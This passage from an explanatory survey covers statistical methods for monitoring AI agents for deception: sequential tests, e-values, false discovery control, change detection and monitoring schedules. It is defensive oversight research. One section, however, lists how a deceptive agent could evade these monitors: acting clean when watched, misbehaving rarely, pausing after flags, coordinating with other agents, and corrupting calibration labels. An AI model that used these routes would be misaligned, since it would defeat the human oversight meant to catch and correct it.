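and otherwise at the runner-up. She stops when the leader's total exceeds the runner-up's by ln(1/c), where c is the cost of a look divided by the cost of a wrong accusation, and she names the leader. Her probability of naming the wrong agent is at most (M − 1)c.

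The condition compares two ways of widening the gap between the leader and the runner-up. If the leader is the culprit, each look at it raises its total by D(g‖f) on average. Each look at the runner-up lowers that agent's total by D(f‖g) on average, but another honest agent then becomes the runner-up. The overseer has to lower the totals of all M − 1 honest agents, so the gap grows by only D(f‖g)/(M − 1) per look. If the leader is honest, repeated looks at it will lower its total until it loses the lead.

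Suppose there are three agents, and the monitor flags honest agents 1% of the time and the culprit 5% of the time. Once the culprit leads, the evidence gap grows on average by 0.0413 per look at the leader and 0.0124 per look at the others, so the overseer should look at the leader. For an error of at most 5%, she sets c to 0.025, which requires a gap of 3.69. Reaching it takes roughly 90 looks at the leader, compared with roughly 300 at the others. Both figures exclude the looks she spends before the culprit takes the lead.

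The runner-up is the better choice to check when a clean result is more informative than a flag. Suppose a monitor flags 99% of a deceptive agent's transcripts and half of an honest agent's. A clean result then almost proves that an agent is honest, while a flag is only weak evidence of deception. With three agents, the left side of the condition is 0.64 and the right side is 0.81, so the overseer should check the runner-up. With four agents, the right side falls to 0.54, and she should check the leader instead.

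The deterministic rule and Chernoff's test make different choices only when the condition for looking at the leader fails. Chernoff's test then picks at random among all the other agents, so it spends some looks on agents that are already clearly innocent, while Cohen and Zhao's deterministic rule always picks the one that is least clearly innocent. Cohen and Zhao compared the two in ten million simulated searches among five processes, with distributions for which the condition fails. Both approached the theoretical minimum cost as the cost of a look shrank, but the deterministic rule did significantly better at every cost they tried. Its search times also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 1.8 to 2.2 looks against 6.8 to 7.8 for Chernoff's test. For the 1% and 5% monitor, an overseer who looks at one agent at a time would gain nothing by switching between them.

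Some agents may be easier for the monitor to read than others. For this case, Huang and colleagues replace the right-hand side of the condition with a combined rate for all the other agents. The overseer then compares the time needed to convict the leading suspect with the total time needed to clear the others. If clearing B to the required standard takes 100 looks and clearing C takes 10, the overseer should pursue A, the leading suspect, as long as convicting A would take 110 looks or fewer.

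The aim of the test matters when more than one agent may be guilty. In an example by Cohen and Zhao, the tester knows that one or two of three processes are anomalous, and in fact only one is. Chernoff's test minimises the time until the whole investigation is over. Once the culprit is the leading suspect, the test therefore probes only the other two processes, and it deduces the culprit's guilt after clearing them. With flag rates of 1% and 5% and a required log ratio of 3, that takes about 243 looks, whereas an overseer who probes the leading suspect first can name it after about 73. She still has to check the other two afterwards, but the culprit is no longer running while she does.

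### Why repeated checking breaks an ordinary test

An ordinary significance test computes the p-value, which is the probability that an honest agent would raise at least as many flags as this one did. The usual practice is to accuse the agent if the p-value is 5% or less. This limits the chance of accusing an honest agent to 5% if the overseer fixes the number of looks in advance and runs the test once.

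Suppose the overseer instead runs the test after every look. If honest agents raise flags on 1% of looks, she will accuse any agent that raises one flag in its first five looks, two in its first 35 or three in its first 82. She would accuse 1.8% of honest agents if she tested once, after 100 looks, but she accuses 11% by testing after each of the 100. Every additional look is another chance to accuse an honest agent that has had bad luck, and she never retracts an accusation when the agent's flag rate falls back to normal. If she goes on long enough, she will accuse every honest agent. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) cite this in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* as a reason to abandon p-values for this kind of work.

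The remedy is to measure evidence as winnings in a bet. The overseer starts with $1 and bets against the agent's honesty, at odds that would be fair if the agent were honest. Her wealth after any look is an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the agent is honest. Wald's likelihood ratio qualifies. With flag rates of 1% and 5%, an honest agent multiplies her wealth by 5 with probability 0.01 and by 0.95/0.99 with probability 0.99, and the average multiplier is

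0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.95/0.99 = 1

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often she can get rich by luck. If the agent is honest, the probability that her wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose α is 5% and she stops betting as soon as she has $20. Her average wealth still cannot exceed $1, because the game is fair no matter when she stops. If she reached $20 with more than 5% of honest agents, those cases alone would bring the average above $1.

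She can therefore check her wealth after every look, stop when she likes, resume the next day, and accuse the agent whenever her wealth reaches $20. However long she continues, she will accuse at most 5% of honest agents, so the test is anytime-valid. Against a deceptive agent with a flag rate of 5%, the log of her wealth grows by 0.0413 per look, so she needs about 73 looks to reach $20, or somewhat more allowing for overshoot.

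The guarantee covers only false accusations. After 300 clean looks, her wealth is about four millionths of a dollar, so if the agent turned deceptive then, she would take a long time to catch it. The next section covers deception that starts late. Her choice of bet also matters. If she bets on a flag rate of 5% and the agent's true rate is 2%, her wealth will almost certainly shrink towards zero in the long run, even though the agent raises twice as many flags as an honest one.

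### What happens when the overseer has to estimate the odds

Overseers of real agents don't know f and g. They must use labelled past transcripts to estimate how a monitor's step-by-step scores differ between good and bad runs. Ville's threshold then loses its guarantee, because the estimated odds may not be fair.

In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) fix this by calibration. They want to detect when an agent's run is heading for a wrong answer, so a false alarm here is a flag on a run that would have succeeded. Another model, the verifier, scores the run after each step. They train a simple classifier for each step on past score sequences and convert its output into an estimated likelihood ratio. They then record the highest ratio reached in each of a separate set of successful runs, and set the alarm threshold so that few of those runs would have crossed it. With probability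 at least 1 − δ, the false alarm rate is then at most α, however long the runs are.

The number of successful runs this requires, at the minimum, is

ln δ / ln(1 − α)

which is the clean-sample formula again. With α and δ both at 5%, the overseer needs 59, and with fewer she can't set any finite threshold.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets of mathematics problems and factual questions with three different agents. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, they allowed a false alarm rate of up to 40% and obtained these results:

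| Method | Failing runs caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio with a randomised version of Ville's threshold | 84% | 41% |
| Estimated ratio with calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 78% | 31% |
| Raw score with calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |

The raw score far exceeded the false-alarm limit, although the verifier's output was meant to be a probability of success. Ville's threshold exceeded the limit slightly, as expected with estimated odds. The bottom two rows are harder to compare because the calibrated raw score had a false-alarm rate of only 12%, when 40% was allowed, and would presumably have caught more at 40%.

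A 40% allowance would be useless for accusing agents of deception, but it makes more sense for saving money. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the method with a 30% allowance stopped failing runs after an average of 5.5 steps, while every alternative took at least 6.8. In another comparison on MATH, it kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens.

A simpler method may work as well. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) raise an alarm as soon as the verifier's score drops below a fixed threshold, which they calibrate on labelled examples. One version keeps the false alarm rate within the limit on average over possible calibration sets, and can work with as few as 19 safe examples for a 5% limit. A more cautious version keeps the rate within the limit with high probability, but generally needs more examples.

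They compared these thresholds with two versions of E-valuator on mathematics problems, conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and a dataset of harmful responses. All the methods kept to their limits except E-valuator with Ville's threshold, which exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on solutions from a weak model, Mistral-7B. An overseer would be most likely to choose limits in this range. On the mathematics problems, the cautious threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as the calibrated version of E-valuator. Alarms also came earlier with the thresholds, after about half of the solution.

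The two papers therefore disagree about which method is faster, but they measure speed differently. Schirmer and colleagues average the delay over only the failures each method caught, so catching difficult cases late in the run makes a method look slower. Their scores also came from verifiers trained to score each step, whereas the HotpotQA scores came from a general-purpose model that stated a probability in words. A likelihood ratio built from the whole history of scores probably helps most when individual scores are crude.

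The quality of the score mattered more than the statistics. The monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs on the dataset the verifier was specifically trained for, but never caught as many as 80% on the provoked conversations, where they used an off-the-shelf safety classifier. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematics verifier with the model's own token probabilities, which required no extra computation, the share of errors caught at a false alarm limit of about 30% fell from over 90% to around 50%.

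Their method can also guarantee a maximum rate of missed failures instead of false alarms. To their knowledge, no earlier tool for monitoring language models offered this. An overseer who worries about deception may well prefer this guarantee, but she needs labelled examples of deception to use it.

### Looking where suspicion is highest

The clean-sample bound requires transcripts drawn at random, but under the search rules the overseer looks where she expects to find something. With e-values, she can follow her suspicions and still make accusations with a known error rate. Each bet she makes with her wealth only has to be fair given everything she has seen so far, so she can choose the next case however she likes, as long as she chooses it before seeing its result.

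Zhou and colleagues built an audit on this principle. The auditor suspects that an AI system performs below a required level on certain kinds of input, so she bets against the hypothesis that it meets that level on every group of inputs above a minimum size. After each result she can switch to a different group, and if her wealth reaches 1/α she declares that the system has a failure mode. In the simplest version she bets on one fixed failure rate, and in a better one she re-estimates the rate from past results before each bet.

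One test of this approach used science questions and a system whose chemistry answers had been artificially degraded. An auditor who knew the weakness was in chemistry could prove it with 15 to 25 observations. An adaptive auditor, who had to learn where the weakness was, needed more but still did far better than one who sampled evenly across subjects. In a second test, on real clinical notes, a language model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall but only 58% in its worst category. The adaptive auditor identified the weak categories and concentrated on them.

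Audits of around 20 cases are possible because these failures are so common. Zhou and colleagues required 83% accuracy for the clinical notes. Against that level, a category with 58% accuracy provides 0.172 units of log evidence per look, so an auditor betting on that category alone needs about 17 looks to reach 20 to 1. Distinguishing a 5% flag rate from a 1% rate provides 0.0413 units per look. A deceptive agent that rarely misbehaves will therefore take several times as many looks to detect, even if the overseer already suspects the right agent.

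Passing such an audit is weak evidence of safety. When Zhou and colleagues used auditors with poor search strategies, the degraded systems often passed. They also proved that an auditor can't meaningfully certify a pass before she has used up a preset search budget, because a strategy that has found nothing so far might still find something later. She also can't estimate how often the system fails overall from cases she picked because they looked suspicious.

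### Accusing many agents at once

With many agents under test, the overseer can limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of her accusations that are false, instead of the error for each agent. A procedure called eBH does this with e-values. If she has tested K agents and wants a false discovery rate of at most α, she ranks them by e-value and accuses the top k, where k is the largest number for which

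k × (k-th highest e-value) / K ≥ 1/α

With 1,000 agents and a target of 10%, the overseer needs an e-value of at least 10,000 to accuse a single agent, but only 1,000 for each agent if it accuses ten. The bound holds even if the e-values depend on one another, which matters when the agents are copies of one model.

The number of looks needed to catch a deceptive agent grows slowly with the number of agents tested, because evidence multiplies from look to look. To make a single accusation among 30,000 agents, the overseer needs an e-value of 300,000. If the natural log of the e-value grows by 0.0413 per look, that takes about 305 looks at the deceptive agent. If that agent were the only one being tested, the same 10% target would require an e-value of 10, or about 56 looks. But her budget doesn't cover 305 looks at every agent, so she has to drop most of them early.

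Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, applied eBH to systems in which one AI model searches for patterns in the behaviour of another. They found that between 40% and 95% of the patterns reported by existing search methods were false. They then spent half the budget on searching and half on testing what the search had suggested, and applied eBH. This reduced the false share to around the 10% target, but also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

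Part of the loss occurs because the standard procedure requires setting a maximum number of hypotheses in advance, and the higher the maximum, the stronger the evidence each hypothesis needs. The paper's method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested instead. To keep the guarantee, it stops testing a hypothesis once the evidence is strong enough or after a set number of rounds, and it lets the searcher see only roughly how strong the evidence is when choosing what to test next. Averaged over all the tasks, DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same guarantee.

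### Where a deceptive agent could defeat these tests

A limit on false accusations concerns only honest agents, so as long as the overseer has described honest behaviour correctly, nothing a deceptive agent does during the test can cause her to accuse more of them. The deceptive agent can still act in ways that lower her chance of catching it.

All the calculations of test length assume that the agent misbehaves at the same rate whether or not it is being watched. An agent that can tell when it is being watched can produce 299 clean transcripts, or 72, and still misbehave the rest of the time. It can also wait until checking ends, which a later section discusses.

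An agent could instead misbehave throughout, but at a lower rate than the overseer expects. In the test of 1% against 5%, an agent with a flag rate of 2% gets cleared 74% of the time. The overseer could test 1% against 2%, but she would need many more looks. The agent might not need to know her thresholds, since any deceptive agent that is cautious enough will have a low flag rate.

Wald's test and Cohen and Zhao's rule also assume that successive observations are independent, and Madras and colleagues assume that the model's output depends only on the current input. A static model naturally satisfies this last assumption, as they note, but an agent with memory may not. It could behave well for a while after every flag, or after any sign that somebody had read its last transcript. Several agents could also take turns misbehaving, so that none builds up enough flags to stand out.

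A deceptive agent can do the most damage during calibration. Schirmer and colleagues assume that the labelled examples come from the same distribution as the runs the monitor will face later, and they note that the monitor inherits the verifier's weaknesses against an adversary. Whoever labels the examples will also label a successful deception "safe". Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs labelled safe are deceptive, and that they have the 100 most suspicious scores. If an overseer sets her threshold to flag the top 5% of these "safe" runs, she will catch 50 deceptive runs and miss the other 50. Her audit will show a false alarm rate of 5%, even though all 50 alarms are correct.

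## How should looks be timed if an agent can turn deceptive midway?

The tests in the last section assume that an agent is honest or deceptive from the start. If it turns deceptive after 300 honest looks, an overseer who has been betting on a 5% flag rate against a 1% rate needs about 250 more looks on average to accuse it. That is more than three times as many as she would need if she had started betting when it turned. Change detection methods avoid this handicap without requiring her to know when the change will come.

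A lower alarm threshold shortens the detection delay, which is the number of looks between an agent turning deceptive and the alarm. But it also raises the false alarm rate, which is how often an agent that hasn't turned deceptive sets off an alarm.

### Shiryaev's rule, for a known chance of turning

Albert Shiryaev solved the Bayesian version of the problem in the 1960s. The overseer needs a prior on when the change happens, and the simplest one gives an honest agent the same probability ρ of turning before each look. If p is her current probability that the agent has turned, and L is the likelihood ratio of the next score, she updates in two steps:

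p′ = p + (1 − p) × ρ

new p = p′ × L / (p′ × L + 1 − p′)

The first step allows for the chance that the agent has just turned deceptive, and the second applies Bayes' rule. She raises the alarm when p reaches 1 − α, which keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α.

Suppose each look returns a normally distributed suspicion score with variance 1, whose mean is 0 while the agent is honest and 1 after it turns deceptive. A score of x then has a likelihood ratio, of deceptive to honest, of e^(x − 0.5). If the chance ρ that an honest agent turns before the next look is 0.001, and the probability p that it has already turned is 1%, a score of 2 at that look raises p to 4.7% and a score of 0 lowers it to 0.67%.

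The first step also limits how far clean looks can lower the probability that an agent is deceptive. In the earlier example, 20 clean looks, each with a detection probability of 0.2, lowered it from 10% to 0.13%. But if an honest agent has a one in a thousand chance of turning deceptive before each look, the probability never falls below about 0.4%, however many clean looks follow.

### Page's CUSUM, for an unknown one

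An overseer of AI agents will rarely have a good basis for ρ. The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, works without it. She keeps one number, W, for the agent, starts it at zero, and after each look computes

new W = max(0, W + ln L)

She raises the alarm when W reaches a threshold b. W is the running total from Wald's test, except that it can't go below zero, so an agent can't build up credit by behaving well.

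In the example, ln L is x − 0.5. Scores of 0.3, −0.8, 1.2, 1.9, 0.4 and 1.6 give W values of 0, 0, 0.7, 2.1, 2.0 and 3.1. On average, each look lowers W by 0.5 if the agent is honest and raises it by 0.5 if the agent is deceptive.

The average number of looks before a false alarm is at least e^b, as Halme and Koivunen (2026) explain in their survey *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*. The overseer can therefore hold false alarms to one in 10,000 looks by setting b to ln 10,000, or 9.21. After the change, W rises by 0.5 per look, so the delay is about 18 looks (9.21/0.5). Making false alarms ten times rarer would add fewer than five looks to the delay.

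The bound is conservative. A closer approximation gives a delay of about 19 looks and a false alarm rate of one in 64,000. Lowering the threshold to 7.35 would raise the false alarm rate to one in 10,000 and shorten the delay to 15 looks.

George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no rule with the same false alarm rate has a shorter delay in the worst case, which is when the agent turns at the least convenient moment. The worst case may not be what an overseer cares about most. Halme and Koivunen simulated a shift from 0 to 0.5 and found that CUSUM had the shortest delay if the change came at the very start, but that Shiryaev's rule was often faster if it came later. So was the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which needs no ρ and uses

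new R = (1 + R) × L

An overseer who investigates each alarm and restarts the monitor if it was false may prefer this one. According to *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011), it is optimal when the change comes only after many such restarts.

All these rules will accuse every honest agent if monitoring goes on long enough. With 30,000 honest agents and one look at each per day, a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 looks means an average of three false alarms a day. The overseer could cap the chance of ever accusing an honest agent by raising the threshold over time, but then an agent that turned late could go undetected for a very long time. Halme and Koivunen report that no procedure can have both such a cap and a finite worst-case delay.

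### Ten agents and one look per step

Now suppose the overseer has ten agents, one of which turns deceptive, and she can take only one look per step. If she checks the agents in turn, she looks at the deceptive one once every ten steps, so the 19 looks she needs take about 183 steps.

A better rule is to stay with an agent while its W is positive and move to the next when W returns to zero. A visit to an honest agent then lasts 1.9 looks on average. A visit to the deceptive agent ends in an alarm about 53% of the time. Otherwise, a few low scores bring W back to zero, and the overseer moves on and takes about 17 steps to check the other nine agents and return. If all the W values are at zero when the agent turns deceptive, the average delay is about 42 steps.

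She could instead always look at the agent with the highest W. With one look per step, at most one W is above zero at a time, so this rule differs from the previous one only when all ten are at zero and she has to break the tie. Breaking it at random takes longer than going round in order, because she sometimes returns to agents she has just left.

| Policy | Looks per step | Average delay in steps |
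|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 1 | 183 |
| Highest W, ties broken at random | 1 | 51 |
| Stay while W is positive, then move to the next | 1 | 42 |
| Look at all ten agents at every step | 10 | 23 |

The last policy needs a threshold of 11.5 to keep the same false alarm rate per step, because it gives honest agents ten chances per step to trigger one. It uses ten times the budget but cuts the delay by less than half.

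If the overseer has several looks per step, she can watch the agents with the highest statistics at once. Halme and Koivunen describe adding a small amount to the statistic of every unwatched agent at each step, so that she can't get stuck on the same few. In simulations, small additions did better than none, but the best amount is difficult to find. If she has priors, she can use Shiryaev's probabilities and pick agents at random in proportion to them.

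Switching between agents may take up a reviewer's time, since the reviewer has to learn what each new agent is working on. Staying with an agent while W is positive roughly halves the number of switches compared with taking turns. Lau and Tay (2019), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sampling Policy for Quickest Change Detection with Observation-Switching Cost*, cap the average switching cost. They also point out that a schedule fixed in advance can beat an adaptive one if results come back slowly, as with a satellite that can take a thousand readings a second but needs more than half a second to exchange messages with the ground. An overseer who waits days for a human verdict on each transcript has a similar problem.

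If unused looks carry over, the overseer also has to decide how quickly to use them. *Bayesian Quickest Change Point Detection with Sampling Right Constraints* (2013) shows that using them as early as possible is nearly optimal when false alarms must be very rare. It isn't exactly optimal, because looks used before the agent turns deceptive are not available afterwards.

### What has been proved about limited looks

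Vladimir Dragalin showed in 1996 that the rule of staying with an agent while W is positive has asymptotically optimal delay as false alarms become rarer. Halme and Koivunen report a stronger 2021 result by Xu, Mei and Moustakides for the case where only one agent changes. The rule's extra delay compared with an overseer who sees every agent at every step stays bounded, even if the agents' score distributions differ. *Round Robin Active Sequential Change Detection for Dependent Multi-Channel Data* (2024) proves a weaker form of optimality for several agents that turn together, and only among rules with the same limit on looks. Its proof covers an arbitrary number of changed agents only if the agents are statistically alike.

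These theorems are less reassuring at realistic false alarm rates. In the example, the theoretical minimum is 18.4 steps, but the rule takes 42. The extra 24 steps are mostly looks at honest agents, and their number hardly depends on the threshold. They would amount to a tenth of the minimum only if the overseer allowed just one false alarm in about 10^52 looks. With 1,000 agents, the rule takes about 2,600 steps, compared with 18,000 for taking turns. Nearly all of the rule's steps go to finding the right agent, so at that scale better information about whom to suspect would help more than a better statistic.

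### When the form of the change is unknown

CUSUM also needs to know what deceptive scores look like. If the mean rises only to 0.25 and the overseer has designed her CUSUM for a rise to 1, the delay is about 1,400 looks. A CUSUM designed for 0.25 would take about 270, but it would take 43 to catch a rise to 1. She can run several side by side, or try every possible size and starting point of the change and keep the best fit. For a shift in the mean, that gives the statistic

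largest value over k of (sum of the last k scores)² / 2k

*Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (Kartzman, Hawkins and Hale, 2026) combines this statistic with a rule for choosing streams. The overseer usually looks at the stream with the highest statistic but sometimes picks one at random, less often as more time passes after the estimated change. With ten streams, though, every look is random until 1,000 steps after that estimate, by which time even taking turns would usually have caught the agent in the example. For ten streams and a shift of 1, the paper's tabulated delays fall from 3.0 times the theoretical minimum at a threshold of 1,000 to 1.7 times at a threshold of 10,000. A threshold of 1,000 allows roughly one false alarm in e^1000 looks.

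According to Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides (2023), in *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing*, random looks at a constant rate ε lengthen the detection delay by a factor of about 1/(1 − ε). Making 10% of looks random therefore lengthens the delay by about 11%. They avoid this extra delay in the limit by making random looks a vanishing share of the total. They also estimate the change from recent observations only, so that a long honest past doesn't distort the estimate.

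FAST, short for Functional Adaptive Sensing and Testing, goes further by learning a change spread over many places at once. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FAST*, consider a curve or map that the observer can see at only a few points per step. They assume that the change is sparse, so that it alters only a few of the components that make up the curve or map. FAST repeats three operations:

1. It estimates the change from a window of recent observations, with a penalty that sets most components to zero.
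2. It picks the next points to observe by how much evidence they would provide if the change were as large as the data plausibly allow. This draws some looks to places it knows little about.
3. It updates a CUSUM, using the estimate it made before seeing the new observation. Because of that order, a threshold of ln 10,000 still guarantees at least 10,000 steps between false alarms on average, if the model of normal behaviour is right.

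Liu and colleagues prove that the detection delay approaches the minimum for an observer who already knows what the change looks like, provided that FAST finds the exact best set of points. A faster search that adds one point at a time can lengthen the delay by a constant factor. The theorem also requires the window to be long enough to learn from, yet short compared with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. Their simulations used windows of 10 to 20 steps and one false alarm per 200 steps. The logarithm of 200 is 5.3, so the windows were too long for the theorem to be much of a guide to those settings.

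The evidence that FAST works in practice therefore comes from tests. In simulations, it detected changes faster overall than any other usable method, and nearly as fast as a version given advance knowledge of the change. On satellite images of California's 2021 Dixie Fire, it checked 10 of 4,088 points every five minutes. It raised the alarm on the 19th image after the heat became detectable, as early as the version with advance knowledge. This was only one fire, and Liu and colleagues didn't test FAST on AI agents. An overseer could try it where a change would show in only a few of many measured behaviours, if she had enough past data to model how the measured behaviours normally vary together.

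### Change detection on language-model output

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes scoring each interaction with a model, for example on safety or reliability, and running a change detector on the sequence of scores. An alarm could lead to human review, recalibration or the suspension of a feature. Xie reports no experiments.

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) built a monitor that learns from healthy runs to predict an agent's next step, then adds up the prediction errors with a CUSUM. It caught agents drifting off their goal in 66% to 86% of cases on four of the five datasets that contained this failure. Dubey had injected most of the failures in these tests, and they weren't deception.

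Even so, the monitor depended heavily on its baseline of normal behaviour. Dubey calibrated it on one model, Qwen 2.5, and applied it to another, Llama 3.1, doing the same tasks. It then ranked failing runs no better than chance and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy ones. After Dubey recalibrated it on Llama, it ranked a failing run above a healthy one 88.5% of the time.

A small error in the baseline can cause this. If harder tasks raise an honest agent's mean score from 0 to 0.5, the CUSUM in the running example gives a false alarm about every 108 looks instead of every 64,000. The overseer could keep a separate baseline for each kind of task, but she would need data from honest agents for every kind.

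Honest behaviour also drifts for harmless reasons. Xie lists changes in prompts, users, retrieved documents, and the model itself. Providers can update a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An overseer could subtract the average score of other agents on the same model from an agent's score. This would remove the effect of an update that shifted all their scores equally, but it would also hide deception that began in all of them at once.

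An overseer may never detect a gradual change if she keeps re-estimating normal behaviour from recent data, because the baseline moves with the agent. Freezing the baseline helps only if the agent was behaving normally when she measured it. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the decline in long dialogues began at the first turn, so there was no earlier period to use as a baseline. Even after the experimenters removed that background decline, a CUSUM (cumulative-sum) rule developed on one model detected only 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on a second model and 1 of 18 on a third. Another rule detected 11 on the second model and 16 on the third, but it also raised false alarms on 6 and 3, respectively, of 12 dialogues with no drift.

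Some failures end too quickly for evidence to build up. In one outside collection of agent runs that Dubey tested, 61% of failures ended within three steps of starting, and the monitor caught under 5% of failures at a 5% false alarm budget. CUSUM is better suited to scores from many successive runs of the same agent, if the deception persists across those runs.

Deception may also leave the score unchanged. When an agent in Dubey's tests invented a figure, the CUSUM stayed flat because the fabrication didn't affect the behaviour it measured. A simple program that compared the agent's figures with its tools' results caught all 26 fabrications that Dubey provoked. Tracking an agent's stated reasoning has a similar weakness. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes sending large, sustained shifts for review, but warns that the hidden reasoning may have changed even if the stated reasoning hasn't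 drifted.

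## Why keep checking agents that look safe?

Under the rules described so far, the overseer mostly checks agents that looked suspicious in earlier checks. But she gets new evidence only from the agents she checks. If she treats a lack of flags as a sign of good behaviour, she may permanently ignore an agent merely because she stopped checking it.

Suppose agents in two departments misbehave in 5% of their transcripts. The overseer reads 50 transcripts from each and, by chance, finds four bad ones in the first department and one in the second. She then divides her next 100 transcripts in the same proportion, 80 to 20. On average, she will again find four and one, which seems to confirm her choice. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed this feedback loop in software that uses recorded crime to decide where to send police. Officers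 record crime where the software sends them, so the software keeps sending them back to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the true crime rates. Reports from the public weaken the loop but don't remove it.

The overseer could correct her mistake by dividing the number of deceptions she found by the number of checks she made, since 4 in 80 is the same rate as 1 in 20. That doesn't help with an agent she has stopped checking, because its last known rate may be out of date.

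### When risk changes out of sight

In *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) work out how much checking this problem justifies. In their model, a hidden risk level switches at random between high and low, and infractions happen only when it is high. A high-risk period might begin when criminals discover a software flaw and end when somebody patches it. For AI agents, it might be a period when a bug in a test lets them fake a pass.

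The overseer chooses a monitoring intensity y between 0 and 1, which is the probability that she catches and stops any given infraction. An intensity of 0.3 can mean monitoring fully for 30% of the time. Full monitoring costs c per unit of time, and every infraction she misses costs 1. A detection proves that risk is high, so p, her probability of high risk, jumps to 1. Between detections, p changes at the rate

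u(1 − p) − vp − kyp(1 − p)

where u is the rate at which low risk turns into high risk, v is the rate at which it turns back, and k is the rate of infractions while risk is high. The first two terms describe the switching, which goes on whether or not she looks. The last term is what she learns from finding nothing, and it is zero if she isn't monitoring. In that case, p drifts towards u/(u + v), the long-run share of time when risk is high.

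With u = 0.1, v = 0.4, k = 2 and c = 0.2, risk is high 20% of the time, so an overseer who never monitors loses 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 per unit of time. Che and colleagues compare three ways to do better.

Under the static policy, the overseer ignores her findings and always puts the probability of high risk at 20%. Monitoring fully adds 0.2 to her loss but prevents an expected loss of 0.4, so she always monitors fully and loses 0.2.

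Under the myopic policy, she updates p but monitors only when it pays immediately, which is when 2p is more than 0.2, or p is above 0.1. After a detection, she monitors fully, and if she finds nothing more, p falls to 0.1 in about two units of time. If she then stopped, p would rise and she would have to start again. She therefore ends up monitoring just enough to hold p at 0.1:

0.1 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 − 2 × y × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

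which gives y ≈ 0.28. Monitoring at that intensity costs 0.056 and the missed infractions cost 0.144, for a total of 0.2. When p is above 0.1 she monitors fully, which also costs 0.2. She has used all her data and done no better than the overseer who ignored it.

Che and colleagues prove that the static and myopic policies always have the same long-run loss in this model. Data can reduce this loss only by showing the overseer when it is safe to check less than the static policy does. In the example, this requires p to fall below 0.1. That can happen only if she keeps checking when p is at 0.1, but a myopic overseer has no reason to check that much.

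The optimal policy accepts some checks that don't pay for themselves immediately. If the overseer holds p at 0.06, she needs an intensity of about 0.62. Each unit of monitoring then costs 0.2 and prevents only 0.12 in losses, so she pays 0.08 for information. In return, leaving the agents unwatched for the other 38% of the time costs only 0.12 per unit of time instead of 0.2. Her total loss while she holds p at 0.06 is

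0.2 × 0.62 + 0.12 × 0.38 ≈ 0.17

She can't keep p at 0.06 all the time, because each detection sends it back to 1 and she has to monitor fully until it falls again. In the model's long run, p is at that level about 73% of the time, so her average loss is 0.178.

| Policy | Average intensity | Missed infractions per unit of time | Loss per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
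| Static | 1 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Myopic, holding p at 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.118 | 0.200 |
| Exploring, holding p at 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.033 | 0.178 |

If she weighs future losses as heavily as present ones, she does best by holding p at about 0.066, which gives an average loss of 0.177. If she cares less about the future, the best level is closer to 0.1.

The modest saving of about 11% depends on the cost of monitoring, c. If c were below about 0.083, the overseer should monitor fully all the time, and all three policies would be the same in the long run. If c were 0.5, the static and myopic overseers would both stop monitoring and lose 0.4. An overseer who explores could instead hold p at 0.12 with a monitoring intensity of only 0.19, and lose 0.32. In this model, exploration therefore helps most when the cost of monitoring seems too high to justify.

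### Outside reports and many agents

Users sometimes report misbehaviour that the overseer missed. Che and colleagues add these reports to the model, assuming that they reveal a fixed share of infractions but come too late to prevent the harm. The reports make the myopic policy better than the static one only if they can push p below 0.1 while the overseer isn't monitoring. In the example, they would have to reveal more than 28% of infractions to do this. The overseer needed the same 28% monitoring intensity to hold p at 0.1 herself.

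When an overseer has many agents and a fixed budget, checking one agent means giving up the chance to check another. Che and colleagues suggest ranking the agents by the Whittle index, which is the monitoring cost at which she would be indifferent between checking an agent and leaving it alone. If she weighs future and present losses equally, an agent with p = 0.066 in the example has an index of 0.2, because 0.066 is the best level at which to hold p when monitoring costs 0.2. Monitoring that agent prevents losses of only 0.132 per unit of time. The remaining 0.068, about a third of the index, is the value of what she learns.

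Unlike the options that Gittins studied, agents in this model keep changing when unwatched. If an agent's p has fallen below its long-run level, both p and the agent's score rise from when the overseer stops checking until she checks it again. If several agents tie for the highest score, she divides her checks among them to keep their scores equal. The rule isn't always optimal, but under certain conditions it is nearly optimal when there are many agents. It also gives a reason for adding a little to the suspicion score of every unwatched agent, as mentioned in the last section.

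### When infractions respond to monitoring

Che and colleagues next let the agents decide whether to misbehave. Opportunities to do so arise only when risk is high, and each goes to a different agent in a large population. An agent misbehaves only if it expects the monitoring intensity to be below its gain from the infraction divided by the penalty for being caught. The agents know how intensively the overseer monitors on average when risk is high, but not what she has found.

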